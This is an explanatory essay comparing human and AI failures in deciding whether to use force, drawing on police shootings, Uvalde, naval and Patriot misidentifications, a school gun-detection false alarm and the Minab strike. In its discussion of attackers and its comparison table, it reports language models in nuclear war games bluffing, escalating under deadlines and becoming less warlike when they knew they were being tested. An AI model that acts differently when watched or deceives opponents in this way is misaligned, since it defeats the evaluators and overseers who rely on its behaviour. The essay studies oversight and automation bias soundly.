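A rumour can distort the software's estimate even when the image stays the same. Suppose the software bases its prior expectation on radio traffic, and reports of armed gangs raise the assumed share of attackers from one in 1,000 to one in 10. The same alarm now implies a 91% chance of a real attacker instead of 9%. If the reports are false, the people on the road are no more dangerous than before. Taylor's trial showed that one false report can strongly affect officers, and a program can make the equivalent mistake even when its arithmetic is correct.

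Software has one advantage over an officer who has heard the radio message, because engineers can withhold the message from the program that labels the picture. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give the message when combining it with the label. The body-camera studies did not test this approach, or whether false radio messages lead the models to report more guns.

AI systems make a different kind of error when a scene is unlike their training data. Olga Russakovsky, who led the Princeton research, blames the models' poor results on training with staged, clear, well-lit video, while real police footage is grainy and jerky. Mustafa and Husain found a similar weakness in software that matches photographs of knives to a catalogue. Its score for ranking the right knives near the top fell from 86.5 out of 100 on moderately difficult photographs to 65.3 on hard ones, which had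 odd angles, bad light or partly hidden blades. It sometimes focused on other metal objects, such as axes. A drone's software may have been trained on thousands of images of rifles but hardly any heat-camera images of people carrying oars at night. An officer may never have seen such an image either, but she knows that people in a flood may be carrying oars.

Attackers will also try to fool the system. In one of Payne's nuclear games, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold again. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign. People fall for the same trick, but attackers can practise against software in a way they can't against a patrol. An attacker who obtains a copy can wrap a rifle in different ways until the software fails to detect it.

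Accidents can mislead as much as deliberate deception. The nuclear games sometimes replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not know that the model hadn't chosen it. Similarly, when people in New Orleans fired into the air to attract rescuers, the rescuers could not know that the shots weren't hostile.

### One mistake in every unit

If four officers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly shooting the man with the oar, all four would make the mistake only once in 10,000 encounters. Four drones with the same error rate, running the same software on the same picture, would all be wrong one time in ten and all be right otherwise. The average number of wrong shots is the same in both cases. But if at least two had to agree before anyone fired, the chance of a wrongful shooting by the officers would fall to about 5%, while for the drones it would stay at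 10% because they would always agree.

If the software mistakes oars for rifles, it will do so at every checkpoint that uses it. Officers' mistakes are also correlated, because they hear the same radio and react to each other's shots, but officers across a district do not all have the same habits.

Buying from several suppliers may help less than it seems to. In English, 9 of the 11 models that Guey and colleagues tested rated the abandoned bag as more urgent when the man appeared to be Muslim, even though the models came from American, Chinese and European companies. Models are not this similar in every kind of decision. In the experiment by Solopova and colleagues, the six models agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the students. One advantage of identical software is that a single update can correct an error everywhere, provided somebody has noticed it.

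### People and machines on the same task

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives police officers and AI models the same shoot-or-don't-shoot task. The closest comparisons are the war games, in which people and models chose from the same list of actions, but those players did not have to identify an ambiguous object or decide whether to pull a trigger. A first test would not be expensive, because Taylor's videos and dispatch messages already exist. A researcher could run a model on the videos thousands of times with the false report, the accurate report or neither report.

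Until someone does this, a comparison has to pair results from different tasks, so the figures in each row of this table do not measure the same thing.

| Condition | How people fail | How AI systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear sights and sounds | Adults mistook harmless objects for weapons more readily after seeing a Black man's face, an effect that brain scans located in visual processing (Columbia Magazine's *The Psychology Behind Police Shootings*) | The best pipeline reported 13.6% of events without adequate support, and all did worse in crowd noise |
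| A false report of a gun | 62% of Taylor's officers shot the man with the phone, against 28% who heard no such report | In the worked example, confidence in the same alarm rises from 9% to 91%; untested on real systems |
| Ambiguous behaviour | Race affected Milwaukee officers' mistakes only when suspects were not antagonistic | Demographic details shifted ratings by 0.207 of a level in ambiguous calls and 0.015 in clear ones |
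| A deadline | People settle for less evidence and make more mistakes | GPT-5.2's median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 |
| Knowing about a test | Officers may take more care, though researchers dispute this | Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 |
| Few real attackers | A patrol wrongly suspects some of the few people it has time to check | A detector that scans 10,000 people raises 100 false alarms for every 9.5 real ones |
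| Several units together | One officer's shot may persuade the others to fire | Copies of the same software repeat the same mistake, and different models can share a bias |

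## Whether there is time for a human decision

If a missile will hit before an officer has read the screen, a flawed machine is better than a careful person who decides too late. American military planners increasingly reason this way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", and AI may eventually start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

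Emergencies differ greatly in how much time they leave for a human decision. That time runs from the first sign of danger to the last moment when force could still prevent the harm.

| Emergency | Time available | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A missile heading for a ship | A few seconds | That a fast object is coming towards the ship |
| A gunman who is already shooting | Seconds for the people in front of him, minutes for those he has not reached | Which person is shooting, and where |
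| A crowd or suspected looters | Minutes to hours | Whether anyone is about to kill or seriously injure someone |

### Missiles

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) says the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then assesses whether the target has been destroyed. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the gun's range at a couple of miles and the speed of the fastest missiles at between half a mile and a mile per second, which leaves two to four seconds to stop one. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the U.S. Navy, says that such weapons exist to respond faster than people can. RTX, the gun's maker, says in *Last line of defense* that Phalanx stopped a Houthi cruise missile seconds before it would have hit the USS Gravely, which had more than 300 sailors aboard.

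If a sailor had to approve each shot from a ship's automatic gun, the ship would probably be hit while the sailor was still working out what the alarm meant. Delegating the shot is reasonable here, but people still decided to switch the gun on, at a time and place where they expected an attack.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. It exempts weapons that defend ships, bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (a saturation attack sends more missiles or drones than a crew could handle one by one), but only if an operator supervises the weapon and its targets are objects. The 2012 version similarly allowed such defences "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

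The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons that target people, but their designers cannot cite lack of time as a reason to skip the review, even if the weapon is non-lethal. This may change because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The case for automating missile defence applies poorly to using force against people on a street. Hardly anything harmless flies at a warship at half a mile per second, so an object's speed and direction are nearly enough to identify it as a threat. A man running along a flooded road could be attacking, fleeing or fetching help. He can also heed a warning, which a missile can't, and people near him may be able to take cover, so there may be more time for a human to decide.

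RTX says that a later version of Phalanx can be used against helicopters and fast boats, and has control stations where operators can look at a target and identify it before the gun fires. Helicopters and boats usually have people aboard, and they are slower than Phalanx's earlier targets, so operators have more time to look.

### How split seconds come about

James Fyfe, a criminologist and former New York police officer, argued in the 1980s that police often create their own shortage of time. He criticised what he called the "split-second syndrome", the belief that every encounter is unique, so no general principles can guide officers through it. People who think this way also believe that stress and haste make some bad decisions inevitable, so criticising them afterwards is unfair, and that only what the suspect did at the last instant can show whether the force was justified.

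Fyfe replied that officers' earlier choices produce many of these moments. An officer who walks up to a possibly armed man without cover may have to shoot when his hand moves, but if she stays behind her car, she can wait to see what he is holding. Fyfe wanted officers to learn what they could about a situation before entering it, and to approach in a way that left them alternatives to shooting. The killing of Tamir Rice fits his argument because the police car stopped within a few metres of the boy. From farther away, the officers could have called out to him and watched what he did.

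A faster machine does little about this problem, because in the same car, driven to the same spot, it would only allow the same bad choice to be made sooner. It would be more useful to the police before the confrontation. For example, they could send an unarmed drone to look at the boy while the officers waited at the edge of the park.

US courts decide whether police force was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution. Garrett and Stoughton (2020) want them to adopt a "tactical Fourth Amendment", which would use research on police tactics to make that judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court moved partly towards this approach in *Barnes v. Felix*. The case involved a traffic stop that began with nearly two minutes of questions about documents and a search for them. The officer, Roberto Felix, then jumped onto the moving car and fired with his head above the roof, unable to see inside.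 Because the lower courts considered only the last two seconds, they could not ask why he had jumped on. The judge who wrote the appeal court's opinion added that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if precedent had let him consider the whole stop.

The justices rejected one part of the syndrome when they told judges to look beyond the moment of threat. But they declined to decide the central issue in Fyfe's argument, whether it should count against an officer that he created the danger himself. A longer view can also help the police. The Court's example was an earlier case in which officers shot at a car that had nearly stopped. The driver had just led them on a five-minute chase at speeds that sometimes exceeded 100 miles an hour and was still trying to get away, though that moment might look harmless on its own.

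Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, set out the police's side in a separate opinion. When a driver pulls away, an officer has a few seconds to choose whether to let him go, chase him, shoot at the tyres or try to stop the car by hand. Kavanaugh is right that each option can get someone killed. More than 500 bystanders reportedly died in police chases between 2017 and 2022. But the options are not equally dangerous. If the driver was stopped over unpaid tolls, letting him leave and looking for the car later seems by far the safest. Kavanaugh answers that the police might never find him and that other drivers would learn to flee.

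Some attacks come without any warning that officers could have acted on, even with better tactics. Kavanaugh mentions a 2023 traffic stop in Cameron, Wisconsin, where a driver shot two officers dead. A researcher who studies assaults on officers told Police Magazine that a suspect lying face down with a gun in his waistband can draw and fire in a third of a second. Officers in the experiment described earlier took slightly longer than that to shoot, even when they were already aiming.

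A machine could certainly react faster than that. But a hand moving towards a waistband may be reaching for a gun or pulling up trousers, and reacting faster doesn't make it easier to tell which. The advantage of speed is that the machine could wait until a gun was visible before shooting. This helps only if its designers use the extra time to keep watching rather than to shoot sooner, and only if the machine can recognise a half-hidden pistol in a few hundredths of a second.

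### Seventy-seven minutes at Uvalde

Police can also take far too long. On 24 May 2022 a gunman entered Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, at 11:33 a.m., and within a minute he was in two connected classrooms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Critical Incident Review* (2024) found that 11 officers were inside the building within three minutes of his entry. Five ran towards the gunfire, but shrapnel hit two officers and they all fell back. After three attempts to approach the classrooms, the police began treating the gunman as a "barricaded subject", someone who has shut himself in and whom they have time to wait out. He killed 19 children and two teachers before police killed him at about 12:50 p.m., 77 minutes after he had entered the school.

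The officers had plenty of evidence that waiting was wrong. A dispatcher confirmed within four minutes of their arrival that a class was in session. At 11:44 they heard another shot. One officer reported that his wife, a teacher, was in the room and had been shot, and the radio relayed a pupil's emergency call from inside. Yet the police spent 43 minutes clearing the rest of the building. When the gunman fired four more shots at 12:21, they started another search for keys, which they may not have needed. He fired 45 rounds in all while officers were there.

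The review found that the most significant mistake was that officers stopped treating the gunman as an active shooter. It also found that nobody had set up a command post or a clear chain of command. Pete Arredondo, the school district's police chief and in practice the commander, had discarded his radios on arrival. Many officers who came later believed that the gunman was already dead or that Arredondo was in the room with him.

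Attorney General Merrick Garland said that "lives would have been saved" if the police had followed accepted practice and gone straight after the gunman (Education Week, 2024). In 2022, a Texas legislative committee had found that the gunman probably killed most of his victims before any officer entered the building, but it thought it plausible that some of the others would have lived if help had reached them sooner.

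Uvalde shows a limit to Fyfe's advice. Staying behind cover is sensible when the officer is the main person in danger, because waiting then does little harm. At Uvalde, waiting protected the officers but endangered wounded children. American police had already changed their tactics for this reason. Before the massacre at Columbine High School in 1999, they normally surrounded the building and called a specialist team. Since then, the accepted practice has been for the first officers to go directly to the gunman, even if they must pass injured people and risk their own lives.

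Faster perception probably would not have helped, since the officers knew within minutes where the gunman was. Technology even contributed to the delay, because once the officers had working keys, they waited to find out whether a sniper and a drone could see him through a window.

An armed drone like those of Campus Guardian Angel might have saved lives for a different reason, because its operators could have sent it towards rifle fire that officers were unwilling to face. The company's drones cannot break through doors, however, so it would have needed another way into the classrooms. Software could also have displayed every shot and emergency call on one screen. But Arredondo had no radio or screen, and officers who heard the reports still waited.

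Clearer command would probably have helped more, provided the commander gave the right order. Arredondo told officers several times to delay going in. The Justice Department recommends that police never treat a gunman who can reach victims as barricaded, and that the first officers be prepared to enter with whatever weapons they have. This approach depends less on one person's judgement because, like switching on Phalanx before an attack, it settles part of the decision in advance. But officers still have to identify the gunman and decide whether to shoot, and some may refuse to go in.

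### Crowds and suspected looters

In New Orleans after the hurricane and in Japan after the 1923 earthquake, people usually had enough time to decide whether to use force, so the speed of an automated weapon would rarely have helped.

A crowd can still become dangerous suddenly. If people have been complaining outside a relief depot for two hours and one of them pulls out a gun, the police have seconds to respond. How they used those two hours then matters a great deal. They could have opened a second queue, found out when the next lorry would arrive, or parked a van where officers could shelter behind it.

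On the flooded road, seven people walking at a normal pace would take about 107 seconds to cover the 150 metres. The one who is running, at perhaps four metres a second, would take just under 40. The patrol is less safe than these times suggest, because a person with a rifle can shoot from 150 metres away. But if the officers and soldiers get behind their vehicle, they can use most of that time to switch on a light, call out and ask the hospital whether it is expecting anyone.

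### A time budget

The hardest case is a gunman who is already shooting. Suppose one opens fire in the queue outside the depot when the nearest officer is 150 metres away and a police drone carrying pepper gel is overhead. The table gives invented but plausible times, in seconds, for three ways of stopping him.

| Step | Officer on foot | Officer operating the drone | Drone acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
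| Alarm: learn that someone is shooting, and where | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Verification: find the gunman and make sure it is him | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Decision: choose whether to use force | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Action: get close enough and use it | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 98 | 25 | 13 |

The drone acting alone is 85 seconds faster than the officer on foot. Equipment that leaves the decision to her saves 73 of those seconds: microphones that locate the shots, a camera that is already filming, and a drone that flies faster than she can run. Waiting for her decision takes the other 12 seconds, in which a gunman can shoot several people.

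Mistakes also cause delay, because if the drone sprays the wrong person, the gunman keeps shooting while the police start again. Suppose each mistake adds 60 seconds, and the drone chooses the wrong person 30% of the time when acting alone. It would then take an average of 13 + 0.3 × 60 = 31 seconds to stop the gunman. If the officer's check reduces the mistakes to 5%, the average is 25 + 0.05 × 60 = 28 seconds, so the check stops him sooner. But if the drone alone is wrong only 10% of the time, it takes an average of 19 seconds, nine fewer than with the officer's check. Someone would then have to weigh nine more seconds of gunfire against the harm to the extra people the drone would spray by mistake.

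The single second for verification is also optimistic. Software can compare faces, hands and objects very quickly, but not when a lorry blocks the view. If three people in the queue are holding guns and two of them are plain-clothes officers, the drone may have to wait, as a person would, until one of them turns round or fires. If the picture is clear from the start, the officer may need two seconds to check it instead of ten. In both situations, the machine saves less time than the table suggests.

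A machine also can't shorten the time people need to hear a warning, understand it and obey. At the depot the police could lawfully skip the warning, because the man is already shooting people. On the flooded road the police would normally have to give one. If the seven people need ten seconds to understand a shout and stop walking, an officer can spend that time watching their hands.

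## Whether a person can correct the machine

In the depot example, the officer's ten-second check justifies the delay only if she notices when the drone has picked the wrong person. Nearly everyone in the debate, from Arkin to the diplomats in Geneva, relies on someone like her to catch such mistakes.

Much of the evidence on whether human supervision works comes from disasters and near-disasters in which people and machines shared a decision. These cases are better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails, which they exaggerate because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator dismisses a false alarm.

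### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. It carried Aegis, then the world's most sophisticated radar and anti-aircraft missile system. At 9:47 a.m. an Iranian Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

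*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, describes how the crew of the Vincennes came to think the Airbus was a fighter. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radar signal with a code. The Airbus was sending only a civilian code, but an operator on the Vincennes also picked up a military one, probably from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and matched it to the plane that had just taken off. This mistake was easy to make because his equipment picked up codes within a set area, which he had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. A sailor then looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it. The control room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the plane had left 27 minutes late.

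Captain William Rogers heard that an F-14 was approaching his ship. One of his guns had just jammed, and he had ordered a turn so sharp that loose objects flew across the control room.

The Vincennes first tracked the Airbus under the number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked it as 4131. The Aegis computer identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the American jet, but the Airbus was climbing at about 360 knots.

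The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which includes comments by senior commanders, explains the error differently. The ship's tapes showed that Aegis had recorded the plane's movements accurately. Yet a petty officer kept announcing over the internal circuit that the plane was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, concluded that the man could not have been reading his own display, which would have shown a steady climb.

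Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested stress, fatigue and scenario fulfilment as explanations. The petty officer was sure the plane was an F-14 coming to attack, and an attacking fighter would be expected to descend.

Both explanations could be right. The reused number may have produced the first report of a descent, and scenario fulfilment may explain why the petty officer kept repeating it with the correct altitude in front of him. If so, the fault lay both in how the machine presented its information and in how the crew read it.

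Rogers was busy with the gunboats and relied on an experienced officer beside him, who was supposed to assess threats from the air and catch such errors. The officer passed on the reports of a descent without checking his own console, which would have shown at once that they were wrong. He told investigators that he had no reason to doubt men he had worked with and found reliable.

Rogers also had very little time. The crew had detected the plane seven minutes and five seconds before he decided to fire, and he had known about it for some four minutes. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision. Rogers could have glanced at an altitude reading in that time, but he could hardly have reconsidered what the aircraft was.

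### The captain who kept silent

Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had also heard that the plane was an F-14, but he correctly concluded that it was an airliner. When he had his ship's missile radar aimed at it, which a fighter pilot would probably have detected and reacted to, nothing happened. The plane gave off none of the electronic signals of an F-14, and his own radar showed it climbing gradually. He told nobody because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did.

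The Vincennes did have the better radar, but its crew was reading it less accurately. Carlson's deference is an easy mistake to make with any impressive machine, because people tend to assume that those with better equipment also have better judgment. His deference also removed the only independent check available. If four officers on a flooded road know that headquarters is watching the same drone feed with better software, each may keep a doubt to herself for the same reason.

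### Why both sides cite the Vincennes

Arkin takes the case as an example of what a machine free of scenario fulfilment could avoid. The evidence for this is fairly good on altitude, since even a simple program could have compared the crew's reports with the recorded track and displayed the word "ascending". Crowe recommended a similar feature that would show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

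Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Carlson identified the plane with a weaker radar, by trying to provoke a reaction and noticing that none came. An opponent of automation can reasonably say that a person made the best decision that morning.

It is also unclear whether a fully automatic Vincennes would have held fire. Standing instructions in the Gulf told crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The Airbus had left a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings. Crowe thought these facts mattered most, and that neither the F-14 label nor the false report of a descent was likely to have changed the outcome. If he was right, software with perfect data and the same rules could have killed the same 290 people. Crist disagreed about the descent and thought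 the last report of it "may have been pivotal", in which case an accurate display might have saved them.

Both men blamed circumstances more than the captain, and the inquiry recommended no punishment. *Tragedy Without Blame*, a Los Angeles Times editorial on the findings, was less forgiving and noted that another ship had read the same information correctly.

Cox adds facts that the Navy first withheld. Rogers had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, so he was partly responsible for having so little time to decide, as Fyfe said police often are. His crew sent ten warnings to the Airbus, seven of them on a military distress frequency and none on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was using. A faster or better-informed decision to fire would not have helped the pilot hear those warnings.

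### Patriot batteries in 2003

Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who overlooked correct data, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system believed false labels during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's own. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile.

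In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles by criteria so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. It also checked for the transponder signal that marks friendly aircraft but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

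That last finding is troubling for anyone who relies on a quick human check. The crew could have corrected the machine by doing nothing, but they might have been killed if the label had been right.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report on Patriot's performance that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Their automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs, came partly from this training. The board wanted more human oversight and better ways of sharing information about friendly aircraft.

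Advice to trust the machine would have been good on the Vincennes but bad in Kuwait. The two systems gave their operators different kinds of information. Aegis had measured the Airbus's altitude, whereas Patriot had inferred from a flight path that the Tornado was a missile. Measurements can be wrong too, but an operator has more reason to question an inference, particularly about an object the designers may not have had in mind. On the flooded road, the drone measures the distance to a man as 150 metres and infers that he is carrying a rifle. If the screen shows "rifle, 150 m" in the same typeface, the officer may trust both equally.

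### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

A person can also recognise the machine's mistake in time and still fail to stop what follows. On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, 16, was eating crisps with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for guns. It flagged something in Allen's hand and, according to the students' lawsuit, put the probability of a gun at 90%.

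The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from the lawsuit as reported in the International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026).

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | The alert reaches school and police staff, after Omnilert's own reviewers have approved it |
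| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer assigned to school safety review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Dispatchers send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

According to the students' lawsuit, as reported in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers then ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". The four, who are Black, sued Omnilert, the county and others in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their claims.

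Three sets of people handled the alert before the police set out. Omnilert's reviewers approved the image. The safety officials recognised the mistake within two minutes, but the principal then revived the alert. Several human checks are safer than one only if each person can stop the process, and here anyone who received the alert could restart it.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Anyone doing this on a phone could easily miss the separate cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds. The inspector general also found that the schools lose control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR television.

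The alert spread more easily than its cancellation because it came with a picture that anybody could forward, while the cancellation was a line of text that was not added to the forwarded copies. According to the schools' own timeline, the first officer arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds like a witness's report rather than a machine's guess that a person had already rejected. Taylor's simulator trial suggests how strongly such a report could affect what an officer sees in a boy's hand.

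The officers might still have caught the error. Len Kamdang, one of the students' lawyers, told Kelleher in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that all of them had a photograph of the boy holding the crisps, and that people had "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". This criticism may be unfair to the officers, who had only a couple of minutes and a small, ambiguous picture. Omnilert's trained reviewers had made the same mistake. The criticism is fairer when applied to the institutions, which had two years to work out how a cancellation would reach a patrol car.

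Omnilert said that the system had "operated as designed", and the schools' superintendent said much the same, as CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported. Both were describing a design in which the software flags objects liberally and people remove the false alarms. According to the inspector general's figures in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Over two years, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required anyone to notify the police. These figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required notifying the police.

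The lawsuit uses the second figure to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false. That is an overstatement, because some alerts showed replica guns or other objects worth checking. Still, any given alert will almost certainly not require the police, and a school official who sees hundreds of such alerts may stop looking at them carefully.

The inspector general found no evidence that the software was biased, reasoning that it responds to objects and movements and does not consider a person's race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects this finding. The inspector general's reasoning is weak, because a detector that ignores race can still misread a dark hand in poor light more often than a pale one. Testing the software on both would show whether it does. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which no test of the software could answer.

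Reviewers also cannot correct the software when it misses a weapon, because it sends them nothing to review. Omnilert is facing a lawsuit over a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, where its software allegedly failed to detect the gunman's pistol before he killed a pupil.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* puts the number of children killed at 123. Estimates of the total death toll range from 157, a UN mission's figure, to at least 168. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

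The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Minab school strike, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who described it to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and a wall had separated the two for about a decade. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

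This resembles the lost cancellation at Kenwood, except that the correction was missing for more than six years. To use it, someone had to copy it from one database to another, which did not require faster reactions.

American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and some targets were surely on file beforehand, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But officials said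 that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the military had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians.

Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools that look for such inconsistencies. If both accounts are accurate, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean the intelligence was sound, relying on a check that Palantir says was never its responsibility.

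Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

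According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. But nobody has established publicly whether Claude contributed to that recommendation, whether anyone looked at a recent image of the site before approving the strike, or how long the approval took. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Humans may be to blame for the outdated record, but that does little to show whether human approval is a safeguard. If an officer approved the strike based on a file that called the school a military facility, a person was in the loop but saw nothing on the screen to disagree with.

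### Experiments on overruling a machine

Each of these cases involves too few decisions to show how often people correct machines. Experiments can measure this, although the participants are usually students or volunteers. In an early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, those students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. Both groups had working gauges that showed the events.

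Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to a decision to shoot in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw aerial pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one of the pictures had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. After their first answer, a robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and they could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another.

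Their first answers had been right about 70% of the time. Someone with that record who gives up two thirds of the answers that a random adviser disputes will end up right on only about 43% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin:

0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.43

The participants were relying on a glimpse, so their uncertainty was reasonable, and people often do well to defer to a good adviser. But the researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. A tired officer looking at a blurred heat image is in a similar position, except that she may have heard that the software is excellent.

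More experience with AI does not always make people less prone to automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national security setting. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone, so it cannot prove that a short course would make an officer worse. It is still a reason to test operators after a course instead of assuming that the course helped.

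The rarity of real threats is a separate problem for reviewers. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, reports that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. School officials who review gun alerts are closer to the 1% case. At Kenwood, the reviewers' habit of finding nothing led them to the right answer, but the same habit would be dangerous if a pupil brought a gun.

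### What would make correction more likely

Some remedies try to make the reviewer think more carefully. Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose ingredients with an AI's help. Participants relied less on bad advice when they had to answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it than when they were shown the AI's explanations. They still followed some bad advice, and they liked the most effective designs least. Police officers who can choose their own software may therefore pick a design that does less to make them think.

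Having the person answer first is also not enough if the machine can then disagree. Holbrook's participants had all answered before they heard the robot. It seems safer to decide beforehand how to handle a disagreement. If the officer on the flooded road sees an oar and the software identifies a rifle, a rule could require the patrol to stay behind cover and keep looking, without first settling which is right. This would take time, and people could die in the delay if the software was right, so the rule suits seven people at 150 metres better than a gunman in a queue.

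Other remedies change the information the reviewer sees. A screen can separate measurements from guesses and show the age of a record. A reviewer who saw "military facility, last checked 2013" instead of just "military facility" would have reason to ask whether the record was still accurate. After the Vincennes incident, Crowe wanted senior officers to confirm important reports themselves, especially reports that change the captain's understanding of the situation just as he is about to fire. This is sensible where a check takes two seconds and the display is directly in front of the officer, but it would not help where the record itself is wrong.

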